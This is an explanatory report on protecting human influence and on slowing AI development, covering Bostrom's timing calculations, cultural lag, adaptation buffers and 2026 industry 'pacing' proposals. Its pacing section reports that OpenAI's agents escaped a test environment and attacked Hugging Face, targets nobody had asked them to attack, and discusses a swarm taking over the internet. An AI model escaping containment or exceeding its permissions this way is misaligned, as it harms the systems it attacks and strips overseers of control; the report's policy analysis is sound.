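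The origins of the vote are also discouraging. Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nineteenth-century elites gave more people the vote largely to prevent revolution. Governments with automated police would have less to fear from a revolt. But taking away an established right is harder than refusing a new one, so votes would probably protect people best where democracy is already strong.

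Owning shares can replace wages, but it protects influence less reliably. Suppose people own half of all capital and an AI-run fund that nobody draws on owns the other half. Both earn 5 per cent a year. The people spend four percentage points of their return and reinvest one, while the fund reinvests everything. After 50 years the people are about 64 per cent richer, but their share of capital has fallen from a half to an eighth. They could prevent this by taxing the fund or making sure people own all of it, but both require a government that still answers to them. Small shareholders also rarely direct the companies they own, and would find it even harder to do so if those companies made thousands of decisions a minute.

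A third proposal is to give everyone a loyal AI assistant that reads contracts, explains policies and bargains on their behalf. Amodei hopes that AI could help citizens obtain everything the law entitles them to and find common ground with one another. He also imagines everyone having a pocket AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down the Serbian president Slobodan Milošević. Such assistants would be very useful to people who have power but cannot coordinate. They would help less once people have nothing left to withhold, since even a perfectly organised strike does not hurt an employer who has no human workers. Richer people could also buy better assistants, and most people would have to trust the company that runs theirs.

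The three replies are stronger together, because voters can protect shared ownership and assistants can help them notice when somebody tries to take it away. All three replies are most useful early, while governments and companies still need people.

### Bostrom's gamble on 1,400 years

In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom asks how much risk people now alive should accept for the benefits of superintelligence. He likens launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest example, a gamble that offers 1,400 years of life instead of 40 breaks even at a 97 per cent chance of death. He does not claim that people should accept every risk below that limit, which varies widely with the assumptions.

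| How people value extra years | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% |
| Each extra year counts a little less than the one before | 93% |
| Years beyond the next 80 count for nothing | 50% |
| Each year counts 3% less than the year before it | 44% |
| The same, but life after the launch is twice as good | 72% |

The second row uses the rate at which value diminishes in Bostrom's main model, a rate he took from health economics research. At that rate, 35 times as many years are worth only about 14 times as much. The diminishing value of extra years also explains why few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. The fourth and fifth rows apply his middle discount rate to future years, which makes a much larger difference.

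Even people with the same discount rate would disagree about how much risk to accept. Someone who expects to live five more years would accept a risk of up to 87 per cent, while someone who expects 60 more would accept only up to 34 per cent. Bostrom's surgery analogy is weakest here, because a patient can refuse an operation, but nobody could opt out of a launch that a few people had chosen for everyone.

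The simple gamble also ignores the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom's formula for the best wait, if every year counts equally, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

Here *p* is the risk if the launch happens today and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub>, which he sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. A negative result means it is best not to wait. For a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives these results.

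| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance that an average person now alive survives both the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 64% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 88% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% | 95% |

Under these assumptions, launching at once would be a mistake in three of the four cases, although it would be justified in all four under the simple gamble. Bostrom thinks safety will improve fastest just after a system is ready to launch, so he favours moving quickly until then and possibly pausing before its full release.

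Counting future people would change the answer much more. Suppose a trillion people will live if humanity survives. A ten-year delay would deprive about 1.8 billion of today's 8 billion people of the chance of a much longer life, because they would die first. If the delay lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 10 billion future lives on average. Not everyone counts possible future people this way, but those who do should accept long delays for small gains in safety. In a note introducing the paper online, Bostrom says any overall judgment would have to include such factors.

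His model also counts only extinction as failure. If a launch left everyone healthy for 1,400 years but permanently without influence, the model would count that as a complete success unless the loss of influence made their lives worse. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about incentives, people without influence might not stay healthy for nearly that long.

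## Adapting society and slowing AI, 1922 to 2026

Votes and shared ownership protect people best if societies set them up early, but societies have often reacted late to new technology. The American sociologist William Ogburn named this delay cultural lag in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that machines and other material things usually change before the laws and customs that depend on them, and that people suffer in the meantime.

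### How long institutions have taken

Ogburn's best-known example was industrial accidents. From about 1870, American factories and railways injured growing numbers of workers, but an injured worker usually had to prove the employer was at fault to get compensation. States began to replace this rule around 1910, after a lag of about 40 years.

In a 1957 essay, Ogburn wrote that to demonstrate a lag, a researcher has to identify two things, show that they once fitted together, date the changes in each, and show that they now fit less well. The length of the lag depends heavily on the dates chosen. A remedy was available by 1884, when Germany passed an accident insurance law, and counting from that year makes the American lag only 26 years. Counting from 1870 until the last state, Mississippi, acted in 1948 makes it 78 years. Lags can therefore be measured case by case, but institutions have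 no single speed. Calling the delay a lag also obscures conflicts of interest. Many employers liked the old rule because it saved them money, so quicker legislators might not have ended the delay.

Alvin Toffler applied a similar idea to individuals in *Future Shock* (1970). He used the title phrase for the stress people suffer when too much changes in too short a time. Part of his evidence was a scale that gives points for events such as marriage and bereavement and uses the total to predict illness. In a study of about 2,500 American sailors, the scores had a correlation of only about 0.12 with illness and accounted for roughly 1 per cent of its variation. Most events on the scale also have little to do with technology. Toffler's proposal that governments should examine major technologies before release has held up better.

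The legal scholar Gary Marchant argued in 2011 that law was falling further behind technology, because laws are written for the technology of their day and because legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower. A US law of 1986, for example, let investigators obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant. Few people then kept messages on a server that long. Most people later did, but a federal appeals court did not find obtaining such emails without a warrant unconstitutional until 2010.

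Societies have often caught up with new technology in the end, but slowly. About 8,000 people died on British roads in 1966 and about 1,600 in 2023, although traffic had roughly tripled. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but British law did not require drivers to wear one until 1983. The law still worked after 24 years because cars had not changed much in the ways that mattered. A law on AI that came as late might no longer fit the technology. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

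### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Societies can prepare for a technology without controlling it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Governments and companies can intervene in the first two stages by changing which systems exist and who can get them. Adaptation covers the other three. The distinction resembles the one in climate policy between cutting emissions and building sea walls.

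One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving access to secret files. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping staff names and addresses private (avoidance). It can make the attack less likely to succeed by training staff and requiring a colleague's approval to open sensitive files (defence). It can limit the damage from a successful attack by planting false documents among the real ones (remedy).

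The effects of these measures multiply. Suppose criminals send 1,000 such emails a month, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $50,000, for a monthly loss of $1 million. If avoidance halves the number of emails, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the cost of each success, the loss falls to $125,000. But if AI then lets criminals send ten times as many emails, the loss rises to $1.25 million, more than the original $1 million. Because a society that has adapted once can fall behind again, Bernardi and colleagues want a continuous cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work.

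They apply the same scheme to people gradually losing control to AI decision-makers. Governments could restrict automation in high-stakes roles, require human approval for some decisions, and remove harmful AI systems from positions of power. Removal is the least dependable, because a government can do it only if people still control the government. In the email case, by contrast, the company remains in charge after the attack.

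### A buffer of about four months

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, writes that the first AI system with a dangerous ability may be extremely expensive, but others soon reproduce the ability cheaply. She calls the time between the ability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. In that time, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare.

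In 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. Here is how that gap compares with the time some past responses took.

| Response | Time taken | Four-month buffers |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine, from published genome to first British approval (2020) | 11 months | About 3 |
| California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, from introduction to taking effect (2025–26) | 12 months | 3 |
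| The EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force (2021–24) | 39 months | About 10 |
| Seat belts, from Volvo's design to British law (1959–83) | 24 years | About 72 |

A defence can also go unused. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt British hospitals, many of which had not installed the fix.

Four months is an average for general ability, so the buffer for a particular danger may be longer or shorter. If criminals steal a closed model or use prompts to get past its safeguards, there may be no buffer. But an open model that needs a large data centre is of little use to a lone attacker. Toner says it often takes a couple of years before a high-end laptop can do what once required a world-class computing cluster.

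Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier and delaying their spread for a limited time. Suppose researchers see an ability coming six months ahead, the developer holds the model back for four months, and open models take another four to match it. Defenders then have 14 months, enough time to pass a law like California's or develop a vaccine as fast as in 2020. The calculation assumes that open developers cannot catch up while the model is unreleased. Toner also admits that several threats at once could overwhelm even a good plan. A buffer is useful against criminals because people have defended themselves against criminals before, but she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that seek control themselves.

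### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) that people should develop defensive technologies faster than offensive ones. He called this d/acc, for defensive acceleration. His examples include air filters and virus-killing ultraviolet lamps for indoor spaces, software mathematically proven to be secure, and tools that help readers judge disputed claims. An air filter protects everyone in a room, so nobody has to decide who can be trusted with it.

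AI makes the division between attack and defence less clear, because a program that finds security flaws helps whoever runs it first. Bernardi and colleagues think defenders could gain an advantage if the best systems find and repair flaws faster than widely available systems can exploit them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) describes a "digital immune system" that learns what normal activity looks like and contains an attack before people notice it. This would address Wiener's worry about slow human controllers, but only by letting machines make more decisions, so it would protect people from other people's AI better than it would protect their own influence.

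In a follow-up essay in 2025, Buterin went beyond defence and suggested building large AI chips that stop working unless several international bodies approve their operation every week. In an emergency, governments could then cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. They would have to agree on the plan and install the chips beforehand.

### Halting AI while people become cleverer

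Yudkowsky and Soares want a much longer stop. They propose an international ban on developing more advanced AI, with monitoring of anyone who owns more than a handful of powerful chips. In the meantime, they want people to work on enhancing human intelligence. They explain on the *If Anyone Builds It* website that the aim is to find a way out of the danger, not to compete with a superintelligence.

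Someone trying to compete with AI has to improve as fast as it does, indefinitely. If AI development were halted, enhanced researchers would only have to become clever enough to solve one problem, how to build a safe superintelligence. A modest gain in ability might be enough for that, even if it would be useless for keeping up with advancing AI.

But if enhancement means selecting embryos, the halt would have to last at least 22 years for the children to grow up and start doctorates. Enhancing adults could be faster, but nobody knows how to do it. Ordinary people would also have to decide whether to believe the enhanced researchers' solution, and they might be no better at checking it than at checking an AI's work. They would have to trust people instead of machines, which is easier, but Vinge's fear of a sinister elite suggests it is not safe.

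### How the laboratories came to favour pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*), but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi says he thinks it is sensible to prepare early, because companies and governments that wait for an emergency may be unable to coordinate or may have to use much worse methods.

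A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training because of the breach. It also reports Altman's remark that society might need time to "harden" against new abilities, which is an argument for a longer adaptation buffer.

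In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but when both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. An AI company can gain a lead by racing if its competitor slows down, and has to race to avoid falling behind if its competitor races. Both therefore race, even if both would prefer that everyone slowed down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He had not favoured a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compared studying those early models to learning human psychology from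 bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he thought an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public.

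Evaluators would help with the prisoner's dilemma by letting each company check whether the others were keeping an agreement. But companies would still be tempted to break it unless they faced penalties, or at least expected that cheating would make everyone else speed up again.

### Delays and proposed speed limits since October

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted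 the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and related work, while smaller research projects continued.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary by Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and cannot check when training starts. Anthropic kept releasing products and announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading. The commentary still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company's October prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

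Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and make companies meet safety standards before advancing further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the speed limit could be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop the next one. Anthropic said it would voluntarily try a 14-day wait.

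A fixed wait between generations of AI has little effect on slow development but greatly slows an intelligence explosion. The table shows how many generations could follow one another in a year if each had to wait before starting work on the next.

| Time each model needs to build the next | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
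| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 3.8 |

A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, however fast the machines work, and give people a known minimum time to study each one. But companies could weaken the limit by using older models for research during the wait, or by making each generation a bigger improvement. Anthropic's version also exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

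Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far a superintelligence may exceed people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limit as a way to preserve human agency. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. This reverses the usual idea that people must keep up with machines, because AI would be held back to keep pace with people. It would also make augmentation useful without a race, since even slow gains in human ability could justify a higher limit.

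Measuring the limit would be difficult. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about ten, and better models have lower values. Perplexity can help compare models, but it does not show how much cleverer than people a model is. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predicted the next word better than people did. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that perplexity also misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, and that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

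### Whether China would overtake

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei shares part of this concern and opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants to slow China by restricting its access to advanced chips and preventing it from copying American models.

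How much time a slowdown would gain is uncertain. Chinese companies make many of the best open models. If those models trail by four months, a year's slowdown in America alone could erase a lead three times as large. But this assumes that Chinese developers would progress as fast without American models to learn from. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that China would push the frontier much further by itself. If he is right, Chinese developers would slow down when American ones did. Nobody has tested this, so a short slowdown is much safer than a long one.

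An agreement with China would avoid the gamble, but chip restrictions make an agreement harder to reach. China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The two governments have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which might help build the trust needed for a larger agreement.

### What a delay costs in lives

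Slower AI could also delay cures. Amodei takes this seriously because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Bostrom cites a rate of 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of a world population of 8 billion. Even on the very generous assumption that advanced AI would have prevented all of these deaths, a one-year delay would, on average, save more people now alive than it let die if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points.

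A 22-year halt would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 17 percentage points to be worthwhile. Yudkowsky and Soares can easily accept a halt on those terms, because they expect extinction without one. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent cannot, unless they also count future generations or the loss of human influence. The harm from modest pacing is probably far below these figures, because doctors and biologists could keep using existing models and many cures would have to wait for clinical trials anyway.

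### Whether anyone could enforce a limit

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that a treaty did not stop the spread of nuclear weapons and will not stop AI. But far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought 15 or 20 might have them by 1975. More than sixty years later, only nine do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes the better objection that limiting their spread took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation, and was possible only because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

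Toner distinguishes the most advanced systems from systems at a fixed level of ability. Training the most advanced systems can take hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which governments can count. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability keeps falling. Bernardi and colleagues report that training GPT-3, an early language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price two years later. If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, a system that costs a billion dollars to train today would cost ten cents in 20 years.

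Limiting the pace of the few companies at the frontier therefore looks feasible for some years. A halt long enough to raise a generation of enhanced researchers would be much harder to enforce, because it would have to stop everyone from building advanced AI while the cost of doing so kept falling. Yudkowsky and Soares recognise this and want to ban research into more efficient AI as well. That might slow the fall in costs, but governments would then have to police ideas as well as chips.

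Zvi reports that even the frontier laboratories have not given evaluators everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets. He also points out that a reluctant company could write a risk report that satisfies the law but reveals little.

### Voluntary restraint or law

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security. The example shows that companies sometimes hold back without an agreement, but not that they will do so when they might lose their position by waiting, or when the danger falls mainly on other people.

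Trump has also favoured voluntary measures. The accord he and six technology companies signed in September covers internal controls and outside auditors but is not legally enforceable. Amodei replies that only a law can bind every company, and he wants states to remain free to set stricter rules than Congress does. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him conceding that laws take time while AI moves quickly, so he also asks companies to agree on standards in the meantime.

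Others think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei answers that AI can be made safe and that Anthropic would stop if it decided otherwise. Zvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this, or how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong in time to stop.
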